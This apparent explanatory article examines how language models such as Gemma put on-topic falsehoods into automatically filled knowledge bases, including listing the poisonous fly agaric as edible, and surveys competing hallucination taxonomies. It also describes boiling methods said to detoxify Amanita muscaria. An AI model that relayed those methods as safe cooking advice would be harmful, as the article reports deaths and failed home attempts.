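# On-topic but false: language-model errors that pass automatic checks and enter knowledge bases

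## How a language model fills a knowledge base, and how one listed a poisonous mushroom as edible

A knowledge base is a store of facts in a fixed form that software can query and reason over. Filling one by hand takes a long time, so researchers have turned to large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to write the facts. Some of the resulting statements are on-topic falsehoods, which are hard to catch because they have the right format, name a real thing of the right kind and fit the subject. In an experiment at the University of Bologna, a program prompted a model for edible mushrooms, and the first name in the answer was a poisonous one.

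Facts in a knowledge base usually have three parts: a subject, a relation and an object, as in "egg, ingredient of, carbonara". Practitioners call such a statement an entry, or a triple. Egg and carbonara are instances, which are particular things the knowledge base has a name for. A class is a kind of thing, such as "herb", and its members are instances, such as basil and thyme. "Basil, is a, herb" is also an entry, and much of a typical knowledge base consists of entries like it.

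Before adding any foods, the designers of a knowledge base write a schema, or ontology, which defines the classes and relations it allows and how they connect. A food schema might include the rules that every herb is a plant, that every plant in the system is edible, and that "ingredient of" always links something edible to a recipe. In mathematical terms, a class is a set, an instance is an element of it, a subclass is a subset, and a relation is a set of ordered pairs. Software can use this structure to infer facts that nobody entered. Given "basil is a herb" and the rules above, a program can work out that basil is edible.

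The inference is just as valid when the entry is false. If the schema makes "edible mushroom" a subclass of "edible", and someone puts a poisonous species in "edible mushroom", the program will classify the species as edible.

### Asking a model instead of reading documents

A language model is a neural network that has learned, from a very large body of text, to estimate which word is likely to come next. To answer a question, it picks a word or part of a word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a word other than the most likely one. The model doesn't look anything up unless a developer has connected it to a search tool or a database.

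A language model can be used to fill a knowledge base in two ways. One is to have it convert documents into entries, which can work well. *Ontology Population using LLMs* (2024), which used the schema of Enslaved.org, a site on the historical slave trade, reports that models recovered about 90% of the triples in a reference set when the prompt included the schema. The other way is to ask the model for facts without giving it any documents.

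In the Bologna study, *Large language models as oracles for instantiating ontologies with domain-specific knowledge*, Ciatto, Agiollo and colleagues (2024) took the second route. They object that extraction requires someone to assemble a large collection of documents, which may be biased, incomplete or unavailable. There may be too few relevant texts in a narrow field, while irrelevant material gets into collections for broad ones. Adding to a knowledge base built from a given set of documents can also mean starting over. They hypothesize that a model trained on a good part of the web has already absorbed substantial knowledge of almost any field, so a program can question it directly as an "oracle".

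However, a reader who doubts an entry that came straight from a model can't check it against a source sentence, as they could with an entry extracted from text.

### The nutrition coach and its schema

The work grew out of Expectation, a European research project that was building a virtual nutrition coach to advise people on what to eat and when. A recommender system of this kind learns from its users, but at launch it has neither users nor data, which engineers call the cold-start problem. In their slides on the work, Ciatto and colleagues proposed to generate the data and to "replace domain experts with large language models" in doing so. Their paper makes a milder proposal, in which experts can then keep, adjust or discard what the program has produced.

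The schema has 54 classes, with "Edible" at the top and all the others below it. One subclass, "Recipe", is divided into cuisines such as Italian and Chinese. A relation called "ingredientOf" connects edible things to the recipes that contain them. The design is based on common sense, and a scientifically accurate version would have needed a nutritionist, according to the paper. The schema started with no instances.

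They wrote their own schema because, with a published one, a model might do well just from having seen the finished knowledge base during training. This meant there was no answer key, so nobody could score the results automatically.

Every class in the schema descends from "Edible", so there is no class for things that people should not eat. Adding any species to the knowledge base, including a poisonous mushroom, therefore classifies it as edible.

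### Four phases of questions

The program, KGFiller, runs in four phases. In each phase, it takes a query template (a sentence with gaps), fills the gaps with names from the schema or earlier answers, and sends the result to the model.

In the population phase, the program collects instances for every class. It starts with the most specific classes and works up to the root, so that it puts each food in a narrow class where one exists. It has four variants of the question for each class, "instances list for class …" and "examples list for class …", each with and without "names only". For mushrooms, it would send something like "examples list for class edible mushrooms, names only".

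Models tend to add pleasantries to their answers, so a parser has to extract the names. It finds the longest bulleted, numbered or comma-separated list in the reply and treats each item as a name. A filter should then remove stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", which the parser would otherwise treat as the name of a food. Each remaining item becomes an instance of the relevant class.

The relation phase gathers ingredients with the template "ingredient list for …, names only", where the name of a dish fills the gap. Each ingredient in the reply gets a relation to the dish. An ingredient that is new to the knowledge base also becomes a new instance. At this point it goes into the broad class that the schema allows at that end of the relation, which here is "Edible".

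That leaves many foods in classes that are too broad, so the redistribution phase sorts them into narrower ones. For each instance, KGFiller sends the prompt "most adequate class for … among: …", followed by "concise". The second gap lists the direct subclasses of the instance's current class. KGFiller moves the instance to the first class named in the reply, then repeats the question with that class's subclasses until there are none left.

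The merge phase removes duplicates. KGFiller compares the names within each class and selects pairs that share a run of more than four characters. For each pair, it prompts the language model to answer yes or no to whether the two should "be merged together as semantic and ontologic duplicates", and a single yes is enough to merge them. The program sets the temperature to zero for this phase to keep randomness out of the decision.

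The redistribution phase can only move a food down to a narrower class. It has no option for "none of these" or for removing the food from the knowledge base. The merge phase compares names with each other. None of the phases includes the question that would have caught the mushroom, which is whether an entry really belongs in its class. All four phases query the same model, so the source of a wrong entry is also the program's only source for where that entry should go.

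Ciatto and colleagues say that one strength of the method is that the finished knowledge base always complies with the schema. This is true, but the entry that lists a poisonous mushroom as edible also complies with the schema.

### Eight models, and four people reading the results

The KGFiller experiments used eight models. Two were OpenAI's GPT 3.5 Turbo and GPT 4 Turbo. The other six have public weights: Llama 2, OpenChat 3.5, Mistral 7B, Mixtral, Nous Hermes, and Gemma, a small Google model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These models date from 2023 and 2024, so their error rates are weak evidence of how a current model would perform.

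GPT 3.5 Turbo filled the schema in under 16 minutes for six US cents. The public models were free through a service that tightly limited the number of queries, but Gemma took close to five hours and Nous Hermes more than fourteen.

The laborious part was checking for errors by hand. Each of the four authors went through the filled knowledge bases independently, and they settled disagreements by majority vote. They concede that their judgments were slightly subjective, especially when deciding whether an instance makes no sense or a relation is wrong. They also published the queries and replies from every run, so anyone can trace an entry back to the question that produced it.

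Reading every entry was practical because the knowledge bases were small, from 433 instances in Gemma's to 1,176 in Mistral's. For comparison, *FoodNexus*, a 2026 food knowledge base that combines existing data on recipes, users and products, holds nearly a billion triples.

The authors sorted what they found into six types of error:

- Misplacement: the instance belongs in the knowledge base but sits in the wrong class. The class may be too general, as when the cat Garfield is an "Animal" although the schema has a class "Cat". Or it may be wrong in meaning, as when the cat Tom is a "Mouse".
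- Incorrect individual: the name means something but has no place in this knowledge base. Their example is "dog" as an instance of "Edible meat". The parser can also cause this error, for instance by cutting "Bolognese sauce" down to "Bolognese", which on its own means a person from Bologna.
- Meaningless individual: the name is not a name at all. This happens when a reply along the lines of "As an AI language model I do not have access to…" gets past the filter.
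- Class-like individual: the instance merely repeats its class, such as "meat" in the class "meat".
- Duplicate individual: apple, apples and apple slices all appear separately.
- Wrong relation: the link between two instances does not hold, such as onions as an ingredient of spaghetti carbonara.

To compare the models they then boiled the counts down to one number, a quality score Q:

Q = (TI − TE + TR − Ewr) / (TI + TR)

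TI is the total number of instances, and TE is the number of instances with at least one error. TR is the total number of relations, and Ewr is the number of wrong ones. The score is the share of the model's instances and relations counted as correct. It ranges from 0, when none are correct, to 1, when all are.

Gemma produced 433 instances, 107 of them with errors, and 989 relations, 290 of them wrong. That leaves 326 good instances and 699 good relations, or 1,025 good items out of 1,422, so Q = 0.721. GPT 3.5 Turbo produced 467 good instances and 685 good relations out of 1,247 items, so its Q was 0.924, the best result of the eight.

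| Model | Instances | Instances with errors | Of which misplaced | Relations | Wrong relations | Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT 3.5 Turbo | 511 | 44 | 37 | 736 | 51 | 0.924 |
| GPT 4 Turbo | 735 | 91 | 40 | 1,061 | 96 | 0.896 |
| Nous Hermes | 1,121 | 123 | 59 | 1,222 | 227 | 0.851 |
| Llama 2 | 665 | 119 | 84 | 1,062 | 197 | 0.817 |
| Mixtral | 841 | 228 | 94 | 960 | 174 | 0.777 |
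| Mistral 7B | 1,176 | 255 | 133 | 1,211 | 284 | 0.774 |
| Gemma | 433 | 107 | 70 | 989 | 290 | 0.721 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 997 | 244 | 105 | 1,329 | 440 | 0.706 |

Six of the eight models score above 0.75, and Ciatto and colleagues conclude that one can build a fairly reliable knowledge base from what a model learned in training. They also see a link between a model's size and the quality of its output, but the table supports this only loosely. GPT 4 Turbo, which they estimate is four times the size of GPT 3.5 Turbo, scored slightly lower, and the 13-billion-parameter OpenChat scored below both 7-billion-parameter models.

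Q also depends mostly on whether the model can list a dish's ingredients, and less on whether it can classify foods, because about 70% of the items in Gemma's total are relations.

### Chemotherapy, pizza and the mushroom

The paper discusses some of the errors in order of seriousness. Most are harmless. The models had trouble getting the spices in a recipe right, and they confused sauces with toppings. Nous Hermes put crocodile and alligator under "poultry-derived food". The paper attributes this partly to its schema, which had no obvious class for either.

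The authors also report hallucinations, a word they use both for output that does not fit the context and for output that is factually wrong (other researchers define the term differently). For the class "infusion", which in a food schema means drinks such as herbal tea, Mistral returned "chemotherapy infusion", even though the prompts had set the context as food and dietetics. The phrase is grammatical and has a meaning, so KGFiller's automatic processing had no basis for rejecting it and added it. Mixtral returned pizza as an American recipe. That answer is on topic, but the authors count it as wrong because pizza comes from Italy.

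Under the heading of "worrying hallucinations", Ciatto and colleagues report that Gemma's first suggestion for the class of edible mushrooms was *Amanita muscaria*, the poisonous fly agaric, which has a red cap with white spots. They write that false information which fits the context "probably represents the worst possible scenario" for building a knowledge base, because it is very hard to detect and sometimes dangerous. A person skimming Gemma's output for things that look out of place would notice chemotherapy among the herbal teas, but a Latin mushroom name in a list of mushrooms would not stand out.

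When asked separately about *Amanita muscaria*, Gemma answered that it is poisonous. The paper describes this second test in a single sentence and omits the wording of the question and whether it was repeated, so the test is weak evidence about how Gemma behaves in general. It does show that the same model could give the correct answer, and that the first question had not brought it out. The original error was probably not a chance result of sampling either, because Gemma was run at a temperature of 0.1, where a model nearly always picks its likeliest words.

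The fly agaric is also one of the best-known poisonous mushrooms. The four people who checked the entries worked in computer science departments and might well have missed a less familiar toxic species, so the error counts depend on what they happened to recognise.

### What the score does with a poisonous entry

Ciatto and colleagues do not say which of their six labels they gave the mushroom. Misplacement seems to fit best, in the variant where the class is wrong in meaning, because *Amanita muscaria* is a mushroom placed in the wrong class of mushrooms. "Incorrect individual" is also arguable, since the schema covers only edible things and has no right class for it. The choice does not affect the score, because either label adds one to TE, the number of instances with errors.

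A basil leaf placed in "Edible" instead of a class for herbs also adds one to the count of misplaced instances. The authors describe an overly general class as "'just' lack of precision" and a semantically wrong one as "a more severe issue", but they count the two the same throughout. So the table shows that 70 of Gemma's 433 instances were misplaced, but not how many of the 70 were in an overly general class and how many were in a wrong one.

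This weakens one of the paper's more positive findings. Misplacement is the most common error among the instances for all eight models. The paper treats it as a good sign that most problems concern placement and that nonsense entries are less common. That is fair if most misplaced instances are harmless, like basil. But a poisonous species in a class of edible ones is also misplaced, and the published counts don't show which kind is more common.

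Q does not measure how harmful an error is. If the fly agaric were replaced with a chanterelle, Gemma's good items would go from 1,025 to 1,026 out of 1,422, and Q would rise by 0.0007. A knowledge base of the same size as Gemma's, with the same relations, would score 0.721 whether its 107 faulty instances were all ordinary foods in classes that are slightly too broad or all poisons.

Splitting misplacement into its two variants would help only partly. Listing pizza as an American recipe puts an instance in a semantically wrong class, just as listing the poisonous mushroom as edible does, but it won't make anyone ill. A score that accounted for harm would need someone to judge what each false entry could do in the application that uses it, which a count of errors doesn't measure.

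The paper argues that hallucinations may be critical when inexperienced people consult a model for information, but tolerable when the aim is to generate data, where some degree of error may be acceptable. This seems right for a missing spice, but it fits poorly with the purpose of this data, which was to supply a system that tells people what to eat. Once the coach is running, its users are those inexperienced people, and they get the model's answers indirectly.

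Ciatto, Agiollo and colleagues (2025) published the paper under the same title in the journal *Knowledge-Based Systems* in January 2025. The error types, counts, Q values and account of the mushroom are unchanged, and the two variants of misplacement still count as one. In the abstract, they claim a quality score up to five times higher than the state of the art. The comparison is with Harvest, a method that ran on much older and smaller models (125 to 355 million parameters, against at least 7 billion for KGFiller), so a good part of the gap may come from the models.

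## How on-topic falsehoods differ from off-topic output and from other errors

The six labels that Ciatto and colleagues used describe where an entry went wrong in relation to the schema. Whether an entry is an on-topic falsehood depends instead on what it states. It has to meet four conditions:

1. It is well formed, with a subject, a relation and an object, each of them a name.
2. It names a real thing of the right kind.
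3. It fits the topic of the question.
4. It is false.

The entry "Amanita muscaria, is a, edible mushroom" meets all four criteria. An entry that fails any of them is either a different kind of error or not an error.

An entry that isn't well formed is garbled output, such as a refusal that got past KGFiller's filter and became the name of a food. Ciatto and colleagues counted 78 meaningless names in Mixtral's knowledge base and none in GPT 3.5 Turbo's.

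If the thing isn't real, it is a fabricated entity. A model might list a two-word Latin name that looks right but that no mycologist has ever given to a mushroom. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, a set of tests for hallucination, give the example of a user asking about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that doesn't exist, and a model replying that the shop is known for its unique collections. (A real thing of the wrong kind, such as a city in a list of mushrooms, also fails this condition.)

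An entry that doesn't fit the topic is off-topic output, such as Mistral's "chemotherapy infusion" in a class meant for herbal tea. If an entry meets the first three conditions but isn't false, it is a correct answer, such as a chanterelle.

### Invented things and false statements about real things

Fabricated entities and false statements about real things need different checks. A program can catch an invented mushroom by looking up its name in a register of species. If an entry wrongly classes the real species *Amanita muscaria* as an "edible mushroom", the same lookup succeeds, and a careless designer might take that as support for the entry. Only a source that covers whether the species is edible can expose the mistake.

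Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) distinguish 11 types of hallucination in *HAD*. Among them, a "fabricated entity" has no basis in the real world. A "fictional attribution" is a claim about a real entity that reliable sources can neither confirm nor disprove, such as an invented quotation. A "factual recall error" gets an individual fact wrong, contradicting established knowledge.

The mushroom entry is a factual recall error, and Xu and colleagues give an example of this type with the same structure. A user asks for three types of pre-trained language model, and the reply is BERT, GPT-2 and TF-IDF. TF-IDF is real and comes from the same field, but it is a formula for weighting the words in a document, not a pre-trained model.

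*A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) also lists incorrect facts, fabricated entities and nonsensical responses separately. Ciatto and colleagues have no label for fabricated entities. An invented mushroom name is neither gibberish nor a meaningful word from the wrong field, so readers can't tell from their counts how many names the models made up.

### Topic fit and truth are separate questions

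An answer can fit the topic or not, and it can be true or not, which gives four combinations. For a question about edible mushrooms, they look like this:

| | True | False |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **On topic** | "Chanterelle, is a, edible mushroom" | "Amanita muscaria, is a, edible mushroom" |
| **Off topic** | "Paris, capital of, France" | "Sydney, capital of, Australia" |

Models sometimes give a true answer to a question the user didn't ask. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a user asks for a Spanish translation of "What is the capital of France?" and the model replies, in English, that the capital is Paris.

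Some evaluation tools already score relevance and factuality separately. *Ragas* (2023), a method for evaluating systems that answer questions from documents, includes a score for "answer relevance". A language model reads the answer and writes questions that the answer could address, and the score reflects how closely the answer fits the original question. The definition explicitly leaves out factuality, so if the question asks which mushrooms are edible, a list of poisonous ones could score as well as a correct list.

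KGFiller rarely records entries that are off topic but true, because its parser attaches every name in a reply to the class in the question. If a model answered the mushroom question with a list of capitals, the program would record "Paris, is a, edible mushroom", turning a true but irrelevant reply into a false entry. Off-topic names usually become false entries in this way, which may be one reason people confuse being off topic with being false when they talk about knowledge bases. But many false entries are on topic.

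### Hard cases

Some of the errors from the KGFiller experiments are harder to place.

Mistral's answer "chemotherapy infusion" names a real kind of infusion, so it would be on topic and true if the topic were infusions in general. But the prompts were about food, which makes the answer off topic, and the entry also makes a cancer treatment count as edible. It got into the knowledge base as easily as the mushroom did, so errors that pass the checks aren't always on topic.

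Whether an entry is off topic depends on how the topic is defined. Ciatto and colleagues give "dog", listed as an edible meat, as their example of a meaningful name that is out of scope. People in some countries do eat dog, so the entry would be on topic and arguably true in a knowledge base of everything that humans eat, but the designers of a European nutrition coach could reasonably leave it out.

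The entry classifying crocodile as "poultry-derived food" meets all four conditions. Crocodile is a food (the KGFiller paper mentions that a few recipes exist), but it isn't poultry. The entry is an on-topic falsehood even if the schema had no good class for crocodile and Nous Hermes could hardly have classified it correctly, because the four conditions describe the entry and not its cause.

Listing onions as an ingredient of spaghetti carbonara is an example of a wrong relation between two instances. Both are foods, and many pasta sauces contain onions, so the error is on-topic. It is less clear whether it is false. Ciatto and colleagues treat it as an error, but they also say that the idea of a recipe varies a lot with personal preference, and elsewhere they wonder whether peanut butter is butter.

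Topic fit is also a matter of degree. To get realistic wrong answers, Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, had a non-expert answer questions from memory. An answer about Roth IRAs, which are US retirement accounts, made up a flat 15% tax on withdrawals, but every term in it belonged to the subject. Another, about the gene-editing tool CRISPR-Cas9, described correcting the way proteins fold, which belongs to a neighbouring part of molecular biology. Someone who had asked a general question about biology would call this answer on topic, but someone who had asked about gene editing might not.

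The definition only works if the topic is wider than the class the question asks about but doesn't include everything. If the topic of Gemma's question were only edible mushrooms, the fly agaric would be off topic because it isn't edible. Every other wrong answer would be off topic for the same reason, so on-topic falsehoods would be impossible. If the topic were everything, nothing would be off topic. For this question, "mushrooms" or "food" would work.

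A rough test is whether the answer would seem out of place to someone who knows what the name refers to but not whether the statement is true. To that person, chemotherapy would seem out of place, the fly agaric would not, and dog might.

### What researchers call these errors

Many researchers would call the mushroom entry a hallucination, but they don't agree on what the word means. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (Kim, Gal and colleagues, 2026) reviewed papers from five major conferences with "hallucination" in the title and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Some definitions cover nearly everything. *Loki's Dance of Illusions* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines hallucinations as plausible responses that are "factually inaccurate or contextually disconnected", which includes both the mushroom and the chemotherapy examples, although it then divides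 hallucinations into types.

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic hallucinations comes from tasks such as summarisation, where the model works from a source text. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one can't be verified from it. *A New Benchmark and Reverse Validation Method for Passage-level Hallucination Detection* (2023) points out that an extrinsic hallucination can be correct. The distinction isn't useful for classifying on-topic falsehoods in a knowledge base that a program fills without documents. Gemma had no source text, so all the mushrooms it listed would be extrinsic, including any that were safe to eat.

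Huang and colleagues proposed distinguishing factuality from faithfulness hallucinations, as a better fit for general-purpose models. A factuality hallucination conflicts with the real world or can't be verified against it. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instructions, the supplied context, or the rest of the answer. The mushroom entry is a factuality hallucination, specifically a "factual contradiction". The closest category for off-topic output is "instruction inconsistency", a type of faithfulness hallucination. In their version, Xu and colleagues classify an answer on the wrong subject as a "task requirement inconsistency", along with answers that are too long or in the wrong tone.

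Both schemes put the mushroom example and the chemotherapy example in different categories. Neither has a category for statements that are both false and on topic, because a factual contradiction can be about anything.

**Consistency with the training data.** Bang and colleagues redefine "intrinsic" hallucinations as output that is inconsistent with the input, and "extrinsic" hallucinations as output that is inconsistent with the training data. They treat factuality, or whether a statement is true, separately. In their example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 is asked in late 2024 about the latest Summer Olympics and answers Tokyo instead of Paris. The answer is false, but they don't count it as a hallucination because it agrees with the training data.

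They separate the two problems because each needs a different remedy. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less without knowing any more facts. The distinction is still in use, for example in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026). But Bang and colleagues don't count an output as a hallucination if any part of the training data supports it, so a single web page that called the fly agaric edible could be enough to exclude Gemma's entry on the mushroom. Google hasn't released Gemma's training data, so outsiders can't check whether it contains such a page.

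Weng (2024), in *Extrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs*, uses **"in-context hallucination"** for output that is inconsistent with source text in the prompt, not for a false answer that fits the context. Weng's "context" is the supplied text, whereas Ciatto and colleagues mean the domain when they describe the mushroom as belonging to the given context. In Weng's terms, the mushroom entry is an extrinsic hallucination.

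### The trouble with "confabulation"

Some researchers prefer "confabulation" to "hallucination", but they use it in incompatible ways.

The word "confabulation" comes from medicine. *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) defines it as statements or actions that unintentionally fail to fit a patient's history, background, and present and future situation. In the studies it cites, fewer than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or fantastic, although popular accounts tend to feature bizarre ones. One patient waiting for a CT scan told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend, and that the friend's neurologist had noticed the patient had problems too and sent him for the scan. The friend did not exist, but the radiologist suspected nothing.

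This is a lot like an on-topic falsehood, since only someone who already knows the facts can tell that the story is wrong. But the clinical term concerns a person's own past, present and future, and *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* argues that a confabulation can be accurate.

In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) use "confabulation" for answers that are both wrong and arbitrary, meaning that they change with irrelevant details such as the random seed. In their example, a model asked about the target of the cancer drug sotorasib sometimes gives the right protein variant and sometimes a wrong one. They deliberately exclude errors that a model makes consistently because its training data was wrong.

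Kim and colleagues use "confabulation" to mean nearly the opposite, a confident error that persists through any rephrasing or change of instructions or sampling settings. If any of these changes produces the right answer, they call the error a "semantic illusion". The sotorasib error, a confabulation in the other paper, would therefore be a semantic illusion under their definition. Yarin Gal of Oxford co-wrote both papers.

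NIST, the US standards institute, defines "confabulation" broadly in its guidance on generative AI, to include confident false content, output that diverges from the prompt, and output that contradicts the model's earlier statements. Marín reserves the word for answers that fall outside the range of plausible answers to the question, such as invented institutions. An on-topic falsehood can't be a confabulation in this sense, so Marín classes it separately as a "factual error within frame", such as answering "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. This is the closest match in the literature to the definition used here, although Marín defines it by an answer's position in an embedding space (a numerical representation of meaning) rather than by human judgment of the topic.

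The table shows where the two KGFiller errors would go. Some placements are judgment calls, because none of these authors discuss the KGFiller examples.

| Scheme | Poisonous mushroom | "Chemotherapy infusion" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Huang and colleagues | Factual contradiction | Instruction inconsistency |
| Xu and colleagues | Factual recall error | Task requirement inconsistency |
| Bang and colleagues | Extrinsic hallucination, unless the training data supports it | Probably intrinsic, as it ignores the food context in the prompt |
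| Marín | Factual error within frame | Probably confabulation |
| Farquhar and colleagues | Confabulation only if the answer varies between runs | The same |
| Kim and colleagues | Semantic illusion or confabulation, depending on whether rephrasing helps | The same |
| NIST | Confabulation | Confabulation |

Farquhar and colleagues and Kim and colleagues classify errors by how they behave when someone repeats or rephrases the question, regardless of whether the errors fit the topic. Kim and colleagues allow only rephrasings that keep the original meaning and add no hints. Gemma gave the right answer when Ciatto and colleagues asked about the mushroom species separately, but that question differs from the request for a list and supplies the mushroom's name. The right answer therefore doesn't show that the mushroom error is a semantic illusion. Going by Kim and colleagues' results, about ten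 paraphrases of the list question would be enough for a stable label, but Ciatto and colleagues don't report trying this.

### Are on-topic falsehoods worse?

Ciatto and colleagues think on-topic falsehoods are probably the worst case for a knowledge base, mainly because people are less likely to notice them than off-topic output, and an unnoticed error is more likely to affect what someone does.

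Good experimental evidence for the first premise comes from a puzzle that predates language models. When people hear "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the Ark?", most answer "two", even if they know it was Noah. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) describes an early study in which participants missed the error in such questions about 52% of the time despite knowing the right name. When the experimenters replaced Moses with Nixon, the effect disappeared. Moses is wrong but on topic, while Nixon is off topic, so the comparison comes close to a direct test of the premise.

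Speckmann and Unkelbach then ran four experiments of their own, with 914 participants. In the first, they warned people that some questions had no answer and offered "can't say" as an option every time. People still gave the mistaken answer to nearly half of the distorted questions. In later experiments, paying people for correct answers reduced the effect only slightly. This suggests that telling knowledge-base reviewers to be careful won't be enough. The participants also knew most of the facts involved, whereas a reviewer who has never heard of a toxic mushroom can't spot it by reading.

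*Fakes of Varying Shades* (Nahar, Seo and colleagues, 2024) provides less direct evidence for the same point. The researchers had ChatGPT write a correct answer, a subtly false one and a glaringly false one to each of 54 questions. In one case, the subtle version changed the colour white to a pale violet, while the glaring version changed it to neon green and added a secret kept by space agencies. On average, the 419 participants rated the correct answers as the most accurate, the subtle falsehoods next and the glaring ones last. The experiment shows that plausible errors are harder to notice, but both false versions were on topic, so it is an inference that being on topic also makes errors harder to notice.

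The second premise has less support. NIST describes the risk as users believing false content and then acting on it or passing it on, and Kim and colleagues argue that a confident wrong answer gives the reader no cue to check. Both arguments are reasonable, but neither is backed by measurements. Nahar and colleagues did record what people did with the answers. Participants clicked "like" more often on subtle falsehoods than on glaring ones, though liking an answer is very different from acting on it. The differences in sharing ran in the same direction but were very small.

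The first of two objections to the overall claim is that off-topic entries are easier to catch only if someone is looking. KGFiller has no check for topic fit, so nothing in the program made the chemotherapy entry easier to catch than the mushroom entry. A person would probably notice the error if a nutrition coach recommended chemotherapy with dinner, but a program that assembles a weekly menu from the same data would not.

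The other objection is that an error's harm depends on what it states, and topic fit is a poor guide to that harm. A drug wrongly included in a list of drinks could be dangerous even though it is off topic, while the on-topic error of listing pizza as an American recipe is harmless. The argument therefore supports a narrower claim that, where people read the entries, an on-topic falsehood is more likely to survive than an equally harmful off-topic error.

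On-topic falsehoods may still do more harm in total because there are more of them. Across the eight models, Ciatto and colleagues found 622 misplaced instances and only 129 that had no place in the knowledge base at all. These counts suggest that most hallucinations do fit the context, although the paper says they most commonly don't. The comparison is rough, since many of the misplaced instances may just have been in classes that were too broad, and some of the 129 came from the parser.

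*HalluTruthQA-4K* (2026), a collection of Arabic answers from one 9-billion-parameter model, shows a similar pattern. Factual contradictions made up 58.9% of the errors its annotators marked, and 92.6% of the errors in science. Nonsensical or irrelevant responses and logical inconsistencies together made up less than 3%.

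## When a knowledge-base entry counts as false

Whether even a short entry like "Amanita muscaria, is a, edible mushroom" is false depends on what "edible mushroom" means. The term could cover mushrooms that are safe raw, that are safe after suitable preparation, that people somewhere eat, or that an authority has approved. These definitions include different mushrooms, so the same entry can be true under one and false under another.

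KGFiller's question to Gemma left open whether a mushroom that needs special preparation should count.

The reading based on approval also requires naming an authority. The North Carolina Division of Public Health (2017) defines "approved" as acceptable to the regulatory authority, judged against standards that protect public health. Other authorities may decide differently. Morrison Foerster's *FDA Releases 2026 Food Code* (2026) explains that the US Food and Drug Administration's Food Code is only a model, which states can adopt in whole or in part.

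### The fly agaric as food

Nearly all field guides call *Amanita muscaria* poisonous. Rubel and Arora (2008) argue in *A Study of Cultural Bias in Field Guide Determinations of Mushroom Edibility* that the label is based more on culture than on chemistry. The main toxins, ibotenic acid and muscimol, dissolve in water, so a cook can remove them by boiling the mushroom and pouring the water away.

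In 1839, the French physician Félix Pouchet reported boiling fly agaric caps for 15 minutes, using five caps per litre of water, then feeding the broth to some dogs and the boiled caps to others. The dogs that had the broth died, and the ones that ate the caps thrived. In Sanada, a Japanese town where people boil the mushrooms and store them in salt, a researcher tested the finished product in 2000 and detected neither toxin.

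Rubel and Arora also compare mushrooms with plants. Guides to wild plants list pokeweed as edible, although its shoots must be boiled three times, in fresh water each time. Mushroom guides list morels as edible, although they are toxic when raw. Rubel and Arora conclude that there is "no consistent logical standard" for calling a mushroom edible or poisonous.

The mushroom educator Debbie Viess, in *Further Reflections on Amanita muscaria as an Edible Species*, accepts that boiling detoxifies the mushroom but thinks the guides are right to call it "poisonous". Rubel and Arora had found no adult death in North America that was indisputably due to the species, but Viess cites poison-centre data for 2004 on a young man who died after eating six to ten freeze-dried caps. She also knows of at least four people who had unpleasant experiences after trying to detoxify the mushroom at home. The recipe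 in Rubel and Arora's paper had a conversion error, equating four ounces (about 110 grams) of mushroom with 250 grams. The toxicologist Michael Beug, whom Viess quotes, agrees that boiling the mushroom and discarding the water makes it edible, but does not recommend it.

The two sides mostly agree on the chemistry, but they disagree about how often people get the preparation wrong and what a one-word label should mean to someone who may read nothing else. The disagreement about the label matters more for a knowledge base, because a three-part entry has no room for preparation instructions.

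A sensible way to choose a reading is to ask what users will do with the entry. Someone who got the name of a mushroom from a nutrition coach would probably cook it like any other mushroom. Cooking a fly agaric that way could make it more harmful, since the tests on the Sanada mushrooms showed that grilling and drying turn some of the ibotenic acid into muscimol, which is more potent. Gemma's entry is therefore false for the purpose Ciatto and colleagues intended, although a cook in Sanada could truthfully call the fly agaric edible.

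### Species that need cooking, and species nobody has tested

The entry "morel, is a, edible mushroom" is a milder case of the same problem. It is true only of cooked morels, though most people would accept it as written. *Understanding the Potential Risks of Consuming Raw Morel Mushrooms* (2025) describes an investigation that found gaps in the food industry's knowledge of how to prepare morels safely. A kitchen that relied on the entry alone would also lack that knowledge.

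Official advice can leave out such conditions too. Hong Kong's Centre for Food Safety tells consumers that cooking cannot destroy mushroom toxins. This is good advice about the deadliest species but wrong about morels, which are toxic raw and become edible when cooked.

Public Citizen's *Mushrooming Risk*, a report by a US consumer group on AI tools for foragers, gives some numbers from the FDA Food Code:

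| Fleshy mushrooms growing wild in North America | Number of species |
| --- | --- |
| All | Over 5,000 |
| Deadly | About 15 |
| Otherwise known to be toxic | 60 |
| Suspected of being poisonous | 36 |
| Toxic raw but safe after cooking | At least 40 |

State agencies that apply the code publish the same figures. The Oregon Department of Agriculture (2020) gives the first three under "Public health reasons" on a sheet about the code's wild mushroom section, 3-201.16. The Georgia Department of Agriculture's *Wild-Harvested Mushrooms* gives all five and adds that the 60 toxic species are toxic "whether they are consumed raw or cooked". Public Citizen's version omits that detail. The figures are at least six years old, and the FDA has since released a new edition of the code.

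The four groups with a known or suspected problem add up to about 150 species, or 3% of the total. Nobody has tested the vast majority of the 5,000 species for toxicity, so the other 97% can't be assumed safe. If a model listed an untested species as edible, the entry might be true, but there would be no evidence for it.

### Two mushrooms that used to be edible

*Tricholoma equestre*, the yellow knight mushroom, was a popular food in Europe from medieval times. In 2001, French doctors described 12 people who had developed rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue, after eating it. Three of them died. France, Spain and Italy then declared the species poisonous.

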